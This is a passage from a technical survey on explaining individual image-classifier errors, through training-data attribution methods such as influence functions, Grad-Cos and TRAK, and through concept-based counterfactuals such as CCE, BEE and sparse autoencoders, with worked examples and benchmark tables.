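This product estimates the effect of one more training step on $z$, not the effect of leaving $z$ out of training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, sums these products over copies of the network saved during training. Grad-Cos uses only the final network and divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives their cosine similarity.

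Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, derive what Grad-Cos measures in a linear classifier. The same result holds for the weights of a network's head:

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(h, h')$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the two gradients, $h$ and $h'$ are the embeddings, and each residual $r$ is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the image's label. Grad-Cos on the head is therefore the cosine similarity between the embeddings multiplied by the cosine similarity between the residuals.

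With only two classes, this reduces to a neighbour search. Suppose the network gives "bee" a probability of 0.8 for the fly on the flower. Measured against the true label, the fly's residual is (+0.8, −0.8) for "bee" and "fly". A training bee that the network recognises with probability 0.95 has the residual (−0.05, +0.05), which points the opposite way. Every training bee's residual points the opposite way, so the most harmful bees are the ones with the nearest embeddings. With more classes, the residuals also depend on which wrong classes the network gives probability to for each image. Using the gradients of all layers, instead of only the head, can make the ranking by harm differ further from the ranking by embedding distance.

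A plain dot product of gradients keeps their lengths, so it gives more weight to images the network fits badly. A bee image with the same embedding as the one above but residuals of 0.6 would count twelve times as much.

Comparing full gradients is slow for a deep network. Yolcu and colleagues needed over an hour and a half for one CIFAR-10 picture with ResNet-18. Compressing the gradients by random projection reduced this to 0.016 seconds, but required about 18 minutes of preparation and 5.5 gigabytes of extra memory.

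### Splitting a score among training images

Representer points, a method published by Yeh and colleagues in 2018, divide a class score among the training images. They require retraining the head until its loss stops falling, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights. Setting the slope to zero then shows that each class's weights are a sum of training embeddings. Leaving out the constant $b_c$, the score of class $c$ is

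$$s_c = \sum_i \alpha_{i,c}\;h_i\cdot h, \qquad \alpha_{i,c} = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]-p_{i,c}\bigr)$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the head gives class $c$ for training image $i$. Each image contributes its similarity to the test picture times a weight, and the weight is near zero if the head already fits the image almost perfectly. Ten very close bees might therefore contribute less to a "bee" score than one unusual bee further away.

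The contributions add up exactly to the retrained head's score, but they don't predict how that score would change if image $i$ were removed from the training set, because retraining without it would give the remaining images different weights. The method also keeps the embeddings fixed, so it misses any effect an image had on the earlier layers. It is fast, taking about a minute of preparation on CIFAR-10 and then 0.003 seconds per picture.

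DualView (DualXDA in its later version) replaces the network's head with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends only on the training images near or beyond its class boundaries. All other images contribute exactly zero, so the list of contributing images is short. Yolcu and colleagues then trace each contribution back to pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. For a slanted 9 that a network had labelled "3", the resulting pixel maps matched parts of the digit to the three horizontal strokes of training 3s. This suggests that the network confused the two digits because they looked alike, and a digit on a plain background offers few other cues.

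### Training on many subsets

Datamodels approach the question by experiment. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced them in 2022, train many networks on different subsets $S$ of the training images and record the output for the test picture each time. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the images in the subset:

$$\text{output}(S) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

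The weight $\beta_i$ estimates how much including image $i$ in the training set changes the output on average. The calculation doesn't use embeddings, so an image can't get a large weight just for looking similar. However, estimating all 50,000 weights for a training set of 50,000 images requires a very large number of training runs.

TRAK, from Park and colleagues in 2023, is an approximation that needs less compute. It compresses each image's gradient by random projection, treats the network as a linear model of the compressed gradients, and averages an influence estimate over several trained networks. Its scores resemble a neighbour search more than datamodels do, although they compare gradients instead of embeddings and correct for curvature. Yolcu and colleagues put both methods at tens of minutes per explanation.

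Both methods describe what a training procedure tends to produce. If only one network in five labels the fly "bee", an average over many networks may do little to explain why that network did.

### A sheep labelled "dog"

A ranking of whole images doesn't reveal which part of each image mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by measuring how sensitive the ranking score is to each pixel of the training image:

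$$\text{map} = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}})$$

Single maps are erratic, so each map is averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the training image. The maps also depend on the test image. In a training image of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. To explain an error, the method computes Grad-Cos with the true label for every training image. The images with the lowest scores are the most harmful. For a sheep that the network labelled "dog", the two most harmful images were a dalmatian and a photograph containing both a dog and a sheep, and the maps highlighted the dogs.

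The dalmatian image suggests the network confused two similar-looking animals. Bacha and George note that the dalmatian resembles the sheep, and the map highlighted the animal rather than its surroundings. If the dalmatian image was labeled correctly, there is nothing wrong with it, and the network would need to distinguish the two animals better.

The photograph of a dog with a sheep allows other explanations. If it was labelled only "dog", training on it taught the network to predict "dog" for a picture that contains a sheep, which is a labelling problem. If it had both labels, the network may have learned to associate sheep with dogs, since they often appear together on farms. The map is weak evidence for either explanation. An incomplete label should have made the sheep's pixels matter, but the map highlighted the dog, which may also have resembled the misclassified sheep.

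Separate retraining runs could distinguish these possibilities, one with the photograph's label corrected, one with the sheep cropped out, and one with the dalmatian left out. Bacha and George did none of these, so the two images are only possible causes of the error.

They did test whether the maps find pixels that matter. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they chose the 20 most helpful images from a pool the network had not trained on. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and took one training step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was clear when they kept 10% to 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

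This is evidence that the maps are accurate for single training steps on helpful images. It doesn't show that they are equally accurate for harmful images, or that they predict the effect of a full retraining.

### Testing the rankings

Researchers can rarely check a ranking against the true causes, so Hanawa and colleagues proposed minimum requirements for ranking methods. A method passes the identical-class test if the top-ranked training image belongs to the class that the model predicted. For the identical-subclass test, researchers randomly merge the original classes into two and train a model on the merged labels alone. A method passes if the top-ranked training image belongs to the same original class as the test image. For example, the top-ranked image for a cat must show a cat, even if the merged class also contains trucks.

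They ran the tests on two collections each of images, texts and tables. The average pass rates were:

| Ranking method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions did badly because a few training images have extremely large gradients. These images ranked at the top for many test images, whatever their class. Relative influence functions and Grad-Cos divide by a vector's length, which removes most of this effect. Bacha and George also found that influence functions often returned outliers.

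Yolcu and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 and added a search for wrong labels. They changed some training labels at random and measured how early the altered images came in a ranking by total relevance, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Per picture (seconds) | Identical class | Identical subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 42 | 0.003 | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 |
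| Influence function, last layer | none | 785 | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 |
| Representer points | 65 | 0.003 | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 1,067 | 0.016 | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 |
| Random ranking | none | none | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Influence functions were best at finding wrong labels, probably because mislabelled images have large gradients. On handwritten digits, they scored 0.991 on this test but only 0.107 and 0.096 on the identical-class and identical-subclass tests, which is no better than chance. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the digit network's last layer has too few weights. For a single error, influence functions may therefore be more useful for finding wrong labels than for finding training images that resemble the misclassified one.

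The class and subclass tests give limited evidence about causes, because Hanawa and colleagues designed them to check whether explanations would seem plausible to users. An image that caused the error can belong to another class, and Koh and Liang found that images of the same class can be harmful. Grad-Cos also has a built-in advantage on the identical-class test, because the residuals of two images with the same label never point in opposing directions.

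For misclassified pictures, the identical-class test is less useful than the subclass test, because a matching label fits either explanation. However, Hanawa and colleagues ran the subclass test only on correct predictions, since a misclassified picture has no matching subclass within the predicted class.

### The dispute over influence functions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. According to *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, because the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on a network's design, depth, width and regularisation, and the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

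In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues questioned what the estimates should be compared with. When the loss curves downwards in some directions, researchers usually replace $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is large enough to make every direction curve upwards. This has the same effect as penalising the network for moving away from its current weights. A network retrained from scratch has no such penalty and may end up with quite different weights. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues cite Bae and colleagues' paper as showing that such changes to $H$ shift the estimate away from the effect of removing images and retraining.

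If Bae and colleagues are right, numbers that match retraining poorly may still describe how the existing network would respond to a small change in its data. That might be more useful for explaining why this particular network labelled the fly "bee", but anyone who plans to remove images and retrain needs a prediction of what retraining will do.

Later work has tried several ways to make influence estimates more accurate. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) attributes the inaccuracy to sharp curvature in the loss on held-out images. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) says that this approach closes the gap between estimated and true influence, and that earlier work on faster calculation did not.

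Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, object that influence functions ignore the order of training. Two identical images get the same score even if the network saw one at the start and the other at the end. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of leaving an image out of one particular step $t$ and following the original sequence afterwards:

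$$\eta_t\;\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Bigr]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The product in the middle carries the change through every later step to the final weights $\theta_T$. This method does not assume that training reached a minimum, but it requires information from throughout training, which someone investigating a finished classifier may not have.

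The disagreement continues for newer models. Sindlinger and colleagues list evidence that even the true effect of removing one training example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, which would make it a poor target to estimate. They also tested influence rankings on language models. To check whether a model had learned a grammatical pattern or fact from the training sentences that contained it, they trained a second model with all of those sentences removed. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

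The same problem could affect an image classifier. When it mislabels a fly, a training image of a bee on a flower might rank highly because of the bee's wings, and the flower might be there only by coincidence.

### Running a removal test for one error

If bees on flowers dominate the ranking for the fly on the flower, researchers can test the flower's role by removing those images, retraining, and measuring the gap between the "bee" and "fly" scores. A second run should remove the same number of bees without flowers, since having fewer bees of any kind could make "bee" less likely. Both runs should be repeated with several random starts, because chance differences between networks could otherwise look like an effect of the removal. If the network classifies the fly correctly only when the bees on flowers are removed, the flower becomes a much more likely cause of the error.

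Choosing which images to remove is harder when many share the cue. Suppose a weight $w$ measures how strongly a classifier connects flowers with "bee". Each of $m$ identical training images pulls it towards 1, and a penalty on large weights pulls it towards 0. Minimising $m(w-1)^2+w^2$ gives $w=m/(m+1)$, so the effects of removal are:

| Images with the cue | Weight on the cue | Drop after removing one | Sum of all single drops | Drop after removing all |
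|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

As more images share the cue, the classifier relies on it more, but each image seems to matter less. With 100 images, the individual effects add up to only a hundredth of the group's effect. An unusual image with an individual effect of 0.001 would rank above each of them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in training sequences, where later examples containing the same information reduce the influence of an earlier one.

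The investigator therefore has to remove the whole group, including images that rank low individually. Finding them all may require labelling the background of every training image of a bee. If most of the bees are on flowers, removing the group may also leave few bee images in the training set, perhaps too few to form a comparison group of equal size.

Some newer methods estimate the effect of removing a group of training images. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) improves the estimate for each single removal before adding them up, though any sum can miss interactions like those in the table. In *GUDA* (2026), Murata, Takida and colleagues make the trained model "unlearn" a group through further training. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the most influential group more reliably than similarity between embeddings did. They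 tested it on image generators, so its accuracy for classifiers is unknown.

Removing bees on flowers also removes the bees, so the result could still reflect their bodies. Editing the training images would be more precise. Koh and Liang extend their formula to replacing a training image $z$ with an altered version $z'$, which changes the test loss by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\bigr]$$

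An investigator could use this estimate to compare two edits to the same training images of bees, one that replaces the flower and one that hides the bands. Replacing the flower should do more to correct the classification of the fly on the flower, while hiding the bands should do more for the hoverfly on the wall. The estimate has the same weaknesses as any other influence function, so the investigator would have to confirm it by retraining on the edited images.

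Removing training images is least informative when the error comes from having too few images of some kind. If a classifier labels a white dog "cat" and its training set contains no white dogs, there may be no training image to blame. A ranking of harmful images would still include some white cats, and removing enough of them might even correct the label. This could suggest that the "cat" images were faulty when the actual problem was the lack of white dogs. Adding white dogs and retraining is a more direct test.

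## Changing concepts inside the embedding

Testing an explanation by retraining is slow, and an investigator often has the finished network but not its training data. Instead, the investigator can leave the network unchanged, alter the embedding of the misclassified picture, for example by reducing the amount of "flower" in it, and have the head compute new scores. If the label of the fly on the flower changes from "bee" to "fly", the flower may have caused the error. However, it is hard to know which change to the embedding amounts to "less flower".

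### Learning a concept direction

Kim and colleagues introduced the usual way of finding a concept direction in 2018, under the name concept activation vector. The investigator collects some pictures that show the property and some that don't, computes their embeddings, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. For an embedding $h$, the classifier computes a level

$$m(h) = v\cdot h + b$$

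where $v$ has length one. A positive level means that the classifier judges the property to be present. The vector $v$ is the concept direction, and adding $t\,v$ to an embedding raises the level by exactly $t$. A simpler method subtracts the average embedding of the pictures without the property from the average of those with it.

Moving the penultimate-layer embedding by $t$ along a concept direction $v$ changes the score gap between the predicted class $p$ and the true class $t^*$ by $t\,(w_p-w_{t^*})\cdot v$. This change is the same for every picture, whether it shows a fly on a flower or a fly on a wall, so a method that explains individual errors has to account for how much of each concept the picture already contains.

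### Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations

Abid and colleagues do this in a method called Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations (CCE). It looks for a few concept changes that would correct one misclassified picture, in five steps:

1. Build a concept bank. Abid and colleagues chose 170 concepts, including objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). For each one they normally used 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without, which need not come from the network's training set.

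2. Learn a direction $v_i$ for each concept. They trained a support vector machine on ResNet-18 embeddings and dropped concepts with less than 70% accuracy on held-out pictures, which left 168.

3. Put the concepts on a common scale. If $M_i$ is the highest level of concept $i$ among the pictures used to learn it, one unit of the concept is a step of length $M_i$. Adding one unit of "redness" means adding as much redness as the reddest example had.

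4. Set limits for this picture. CCE can't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent, and it can't raise a concept above the highest level seen in the examples. The amount $a_i$ of concept $i$ therefore has the upper limit

$$a_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i(h) > 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{M_i-m_i(h)}{M_i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A lower limit restricts removals in the same way.

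5. Search for the amounts that minimise

$$-\log p_{t^*}\Bigl(h+\sum_i a_i M_i v_i\Bigr) + \alpha\sum_i |a_i| + \beta\,\lVert a\rVert_2$$

where $p_{t^*}$ is the probability of the true class. The first term rewards correcting the label. The second pushes the amounts of unhelpful concepts towards zero, which keeps the explanation short, and the third discourages large changes. Whenever an amount crosses its limit, the search moves it back.

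The final amounts are the concept scores. A large positive score means that adding the concept would make the true class more likely, and a large negative score means that removing it would. The search takes under 0.3 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor, but it requires the true label.

### Stripes or snow

Abid and colleagues illustrate the scores with a zebra that a network labelled "African hunting dog". "Stripes" gets a large positive score, while "polka dots" and "dogness" get negative ones. Stripes are a core feature of zebras, so these scores suggest that the error arose because the two animals looked alike in this image, where the zebra's stripes were too faint and its coat resembled the dog's blotched coat. If "grass" had scored highest, it would have suggested that the network relied on a spurious cue, the grass zebras often stand on, to recognise them.

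One experiment with CCE used a classifier whose training pictures of dogs all contained snow. The classifier misclassified many dogs in pictures without snow, and CCE gave "snow" a high positive score for these errors. Snow doesn't help to define a dog, so the score points to a learned bias.

The sign of the score alone doesn't separate the two explanations. "Stripes" and "snow" both get positive scores because both are missing or weak, while the flower behind a fly labelled "bee" should get a negative score because it is present. To separate the explanations, a person has to judge whether the concept helps to define one of the two classes. This can be hard because a concept score doesn't show where in the picture the concept appears. "Greenness", for example, helps to define a Granny Smith apple, but it could also describe the lawn behind the apple.

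### Twenty models with a planted cue

To test whether CCE names the right concept, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each classifier's 750 training pictures, one class always appeared with the same object or setting. They trained only the head, using a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet. They then ran CCE on 50 misclassified pictures of the affected class without the cue, and counted how often the cue was among the top three concepts:

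| Method | Cue in top three | Typical rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control model | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

The ranks are averages of the 20 medians. CoCoX is an earlier method that also explains errors by changing concepts. Its public code didn't include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues rebuilt it from the description with several changes. The original might perform differently.

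The control models were trained on pictures of the same kinds of animals in random settings. Their low figure shows that CCE doesn't simply name the cue whenever a picture lacks it. The published results for the 20 scenarios average nearly 7%, not 4%, and all of that average comes from three scenarios. CCE named "water" for 66% of birds even with the control model, perhaps because birds and water appear together in ordinary pictures too.

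The experiment shows convincingly that CCE can find a cue that a model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that the cue caused each error. In the scenario where every training elephant appeared with a building, the classifier misclassified 28% of elephants without a building and 18% of those with one. If the two sets of pictures were otherwise alike, adding a building would have corrected only about a third of the errors, yet CCE put "building" in the top three for every error it examined. Each percentage comes from only 50 pictures, so the share is rough, but some of the elephants without a building were probably misclassified for other reasons, such as an awkward pose.

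The formula for the score gap would predict this. If the head gives "elephant" a high weight along the building direction, adding "building" helps any elephant picture without one, whatever caused the error. Adding a concept can also change an answer that never depended on it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a network that correctly labelled a street scene "driveway". Removing a concept from the embedding left the label unchanged, but then adding another changed it to "apartment building" in one trial and "runway" in a second.

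In a smaller test, Abid and colleagues gradually turned 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples grey. As the colour faded, the network's probability for "Granny Smith" fell and the CCE score for "greenness" rose. Only the colour had changed, so "greenness" was the correct explanation.

Abid and colleagues also made the cues weaker and ran CCE on groups of errors. CCE still found the cue in most scenarios when only about 20% of the affected class's training pictures contained it. In models with two cues, such as dogs with either water or a bed, changing one concept at a time suggested "water" even for dogs already in water. The limits lowered the score for "water", though the paper shows this only for selected examples.

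### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to two medical classifiers without planted cues. The first was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of skin into 114 conditions with 20% accuracy. They added eight concepts to the bank, including "dark skin type", "skin hair" and several kinds of blur. Most of the eight were learned from only 25 pairs of pictures.

The training set for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 pictures of the lightest skin, 137 of intermediate skin and 24 of dark skin. Dark skin made up about 6% of these pictures, compared with about 14% of the whole collection. The model misclassified 24 test pictures of the condition on dark skin, and in 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. This is consistent with the model having learned a bias because it had few training pictures of the condition on dark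 skin.

A model with 20% accuracy gets most pictures of light skin wrong too, so some of the 24 errors probably had nothing to do with skin tone. The result would be stronger if CCE were also run on dark-skin pictures of conditions with a more balanced training set, to see whether skin tone appears less often in its explanations.

For other skin pictures, CCE's explanations were blur, hair or too little zoom, which a dermatologist confirmed were plausible. CCE also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues attribute this to concepts having similar directions and say that users can easily discard such suggestions. But a user who keeps only the concepts that seem sensible may end up with an explanation that reflects their own expectations.

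The second classifier looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It had learned from frontal X-rays at one hospital, and Abid and colleagues tested it on images from another hospital that also took X-rays from the side. For all 150 misclassified side views in their sample, "lateral view" had the most negative score. Here too, they didn't report the scores for side views that the model classified correctly. The side views very likely caused trouble, since the training data contained none, but individual errors could still have had other causes.

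### When the right concept is missing from the bank

CCE can only name concepts in its bank. Abid and colleagues repeated their planted-cue experiment after deleting the cue from the bank, and averaged the ranks of the remaining concepts over 50 errors:

| Class and deleted cue | Highest-ranked remaining concepts |
|---|---|
| Dog, bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dog, snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
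| Bear, chair | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Elephant, building | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

They describe these concepts as hints at the missing cue. "Sofa" and "bedclothes" suggest a bedroom, and a room full of plates and lamps might lead someone to think of chairs. The elephant list is more misleading. An investigator who saw "horse" and "cow" at the top might conclude that the elephants didn't look enough like large animals and diagnose a look-alike error, although the planted cue was a building.

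*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to notice an inadequate concept bank. The method measures how much the embeddings at a layer vary across a set of pictures, then estimates the share of this variation that each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class labels. It also reports the share that nothing in the bank explains. A large unexplained share may mean that the bank lacks an important concept, or that the network represents a concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. Because ICON describes a whole layer, it can't show whether the missing concept mattered for one particular picture.

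### Searching descriptions instead of a fixed bank

Other methods take their concepts from text. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, first train a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to those of CLIP, which can compare pictures with text. For a description such as "orange plumage", they find the direction $u$ in which a small change to the classifier's embedding most increases its similarity to the text. With a linear head, the influence of the description on the predicted class is

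$$\text{influence} = w_p\cdot \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

This is the directional derivative of the class score, the rate at which the score rises as the embedding moves in that direction. The method ranks 130 descriptions for each prediction. A language model generates 100 of them from the class name alone, and a model that also takes the image as input generates the other 30.

A classifier mislabelled a jay as a "little blue heron". Two earlier methods produced general descriptions such as "bird in motion", which had slightly negative influence. The new method chose "wetland habitat", which had an influence of +0.059. Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on a spurious correlation with the background.

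The wetland explanation is plausible, but the score doesn't establish it. The influence measures the effect of adding more "wetland" to the embedding, not how much was already there. The method generates descriptions for the predicted class, so wetlands are likely to be listed for any bird that a model mistakes for a heron. The formula also leaves out the true class. A description that raised the scores of "jay" and "little blue heron" equally wouldn't explain why the classifier confused them, so someone investigating an error should use $w_p-w_{t^*}$ instead of $w_p$. The study reports no test in which the jay's background was replaced.

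Yamauchi and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. With ResNet-50, the top three descriptions from their method had an average influence of 0.069, compared with 0.035 for the best earlier method. But their method chooses descriptions by influence, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Their method also did best when they took larger steps and measured confidence in the predicted class relative to the closest competing class. This comparison is fairer, although the steps still followed the same directions.

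### Reading spurious cues from the head's weights

If text and pictures share an embedding space, an investigator can look for spurious cues in the head without any misclassified pictures. In the method that Paduraru and colleagues call BEE, each class's weights start out as CLIP's embedding of the class name. Training then moves them towards whatever helps to recognise the class in the training pictures. BEE extracts concepts from captions of those pictures, removes any related to a class, and scores each remaining concept $q$ for class $c$ using its text embedding $e_q$:

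$$\text{score}(c,q) = w_c\cdot e_q - \min_{c'} w_{c'}\cdot e_q$$

A high score means that the concept favours class $c$ much more than it favours at least one other class.

One of the concepts for ImageNet's "fire truck" class was "firemen". To test it, Paduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked that the pictures showed what they were meant to show. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly classified all the pictures without firemen, but only 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none of them contained a fire truck.

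In another test, adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%. The classifier labeled only 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster", the expected error, so the rest of the drop must have other explanations. ImageNet also has a class for carbonara, a pasta dish, so some of the new labels may have been reasonable.

Other ImageNet networks also misclassified some of the pictures of peafowl with firemen. ResNet-50 classified 30.1% of them correctly, a large vision transformer 55.9%, and Swin-B, a newer transformer design, 81.5%. All three classified every plain peafowl correctly. This suggests that the networks learned the association from ImageNet, though firemen also make a picture more crowded, which could lower accuracy by itself.

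BEE lists suspect concepts for each class rather than explaining individual errors. Because it removes class-related concepts in advance, it can never return a core feature, so it can't identify a look-alike error. An investigator could still check whether the misclassified picture contains one of the listed concepts. If it does, replacing the minimum in the formula with the true class's value would show whether the concept favours the predicted class over the true one.

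### Features that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples or text. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding $x$ as a long list $z$ of mostly inactive features, then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the average size of the features, so a few features have to account for each embedding. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate it most, so a feature could reveal a cue nobody had thought to put in a concept bank.

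In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tried this on a network that classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers for each square of a 7 by 7 grid into 8,192 features. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as biplane struts, landing gear or passenger windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

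| Change | Average drop in the true class's lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero everywhere in the picture | 0.113 | 0% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 region around the patch | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 region | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The features helped locate parts of the image that mattered, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over many features and parts of the image. Blurring a region also removes parts of the aircraft that the feature doesn't represent, so its effect isn't directly comparable to that of changing the feature.

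The network classified most test pictures correctly, often by a wide margin. A drop of 0.113 can't overturn a lead of 5, but it could change the label of a misclassified picture if the wrong label was only just ahead. The study therefore doesn't rule out explaining borderline errors this way. For confident errors, an investigator would probably have to suppress a group of related features, which Sharma proposes as future work.

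The names were also approximate. The feature for landing gear sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 strongest patches all showed Boeing 737s. It may represent something closer to "the underside of a 737" than landing gear in general.

### When a direction mixes two concepts

Bands and flowers often appear together in pictures of bees, so a "bands" direction learned from such pictures may partly point towards flowers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concepts entangled, and notes that a test of the model's sensitivity to one will also include the effect of the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie", whose directions are similar because both appear mostly in pictures of men.

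Entanglement can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has one entry for bands and one for flower, and that the head ignores bands completely:

$$\text{gap between "bee" and "fly"} = \text{flower} - 0.5$$

A banded hoverfly on a flower has the embedding (0.9, 1.0), so its gap is +0.5 and the label is "bee". The flower alone causes this error. Removing all the banding along a clean bands direction, (1, 0), leaves the gap at +0.5. A step of −1 along an entangled direction, (0.8, 0.6), gives the embedding (0.1, 0.4) and a gap of −0.1. The label changes to "fly", and the investigator wrongly concludes that the bands caused the error.

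High accuracy on held-out pictures doesn't show that a classifier has learned the concept itself rather than features that often appear with it. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise a concept such as "horse" in ResNet-50's activations, then collected pictures without horses that the classifier wrongly flagged. It trained a second classifier to recognise those pictures, without showing it any horses. Across 148 concepts, the second classifiers still identified the original concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The average cosine similarity between the two classifiers' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

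Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list CCE among the methods that rely on this kind of accuracy. CCE set its threshold at 70%, which a typical direction learned without the concept would have passed in their experiment. CCE used a different network and more examples per concept, so its directions may represent the concepts better, but passing the threshold doesn't confirm that.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts the directions after training to make them perpendicular. This reduced side effects on related concepts when the method removed a cue. ICON takes the other concepts into account from the start. Rane and colleagues tested it on a skin-cancer network whose training images never included a microscope lens artefact. They audited the network with pictures in which the lens often accompanied melanoma. An ordinary linear classifier attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the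 lens, while ICON attributed less than 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained with the artefact, the importance ICON attributed to it for the final scores rose to 43% as the artefact became more common. An investigator could use such an audit to check whether a network has learned a cue before blaming that cue for an error.

Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. In small artificial examples, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the autoencoder mixed part of one feature into the direction for another when the two tended to occur together, but not when they were independent.

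### Embeddings that no picture has

Even a clean direction can lead to an embedding that no photograph would produce. For example, every entry of a ResNet-18 embedding is an average of non-negative numbers, but subtracting a concept direction can make an entry negative. The head will still compute scores from this impossible embedding, but they may differ from the scores the whole network would give a real picture of the fly without its flower.

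CCE's limits only partly help with this, because they apply to one concept at a time. "Snow" and "bed" might each stay within their limits even though no training picture combined them. And if the two directions overlap, adding both can raise snow above its highest level in any example. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which studies a classifier of private and public photographs, sets a stricter rule by changing only concepts grounded in the picture. This makes the changes more realistic, but if the rule forbids adding absent concepts, it can't explain errors such as the misclassified dog without snow.

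Viewing the altered embedding as an image may also help. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) train a map from the classifier's embeddings back to images, so that a person can watch the image change as its embedding moves towards another class. Such a map will produce an image even for an embedding that no real image would produce, so the investigator can run the new image through the network and compare its embedding with the intended one. If they differ substantially, changing the photograph itself is a safer test.

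## Changing the image, or testing many images like it

The most direct way to find out whether a flower caused a classifier to label a fly as a "bee" is to remove the flower from the photograph and classify the new picture. Unlike editing the embedding, this tests the whole network on an actual picture. However, it is hard to remove the flower without changing anything else. Researchers can also collect or generate many pictures that share the suspected cause and count how often the same error occurs.

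### Removing or replacing the background

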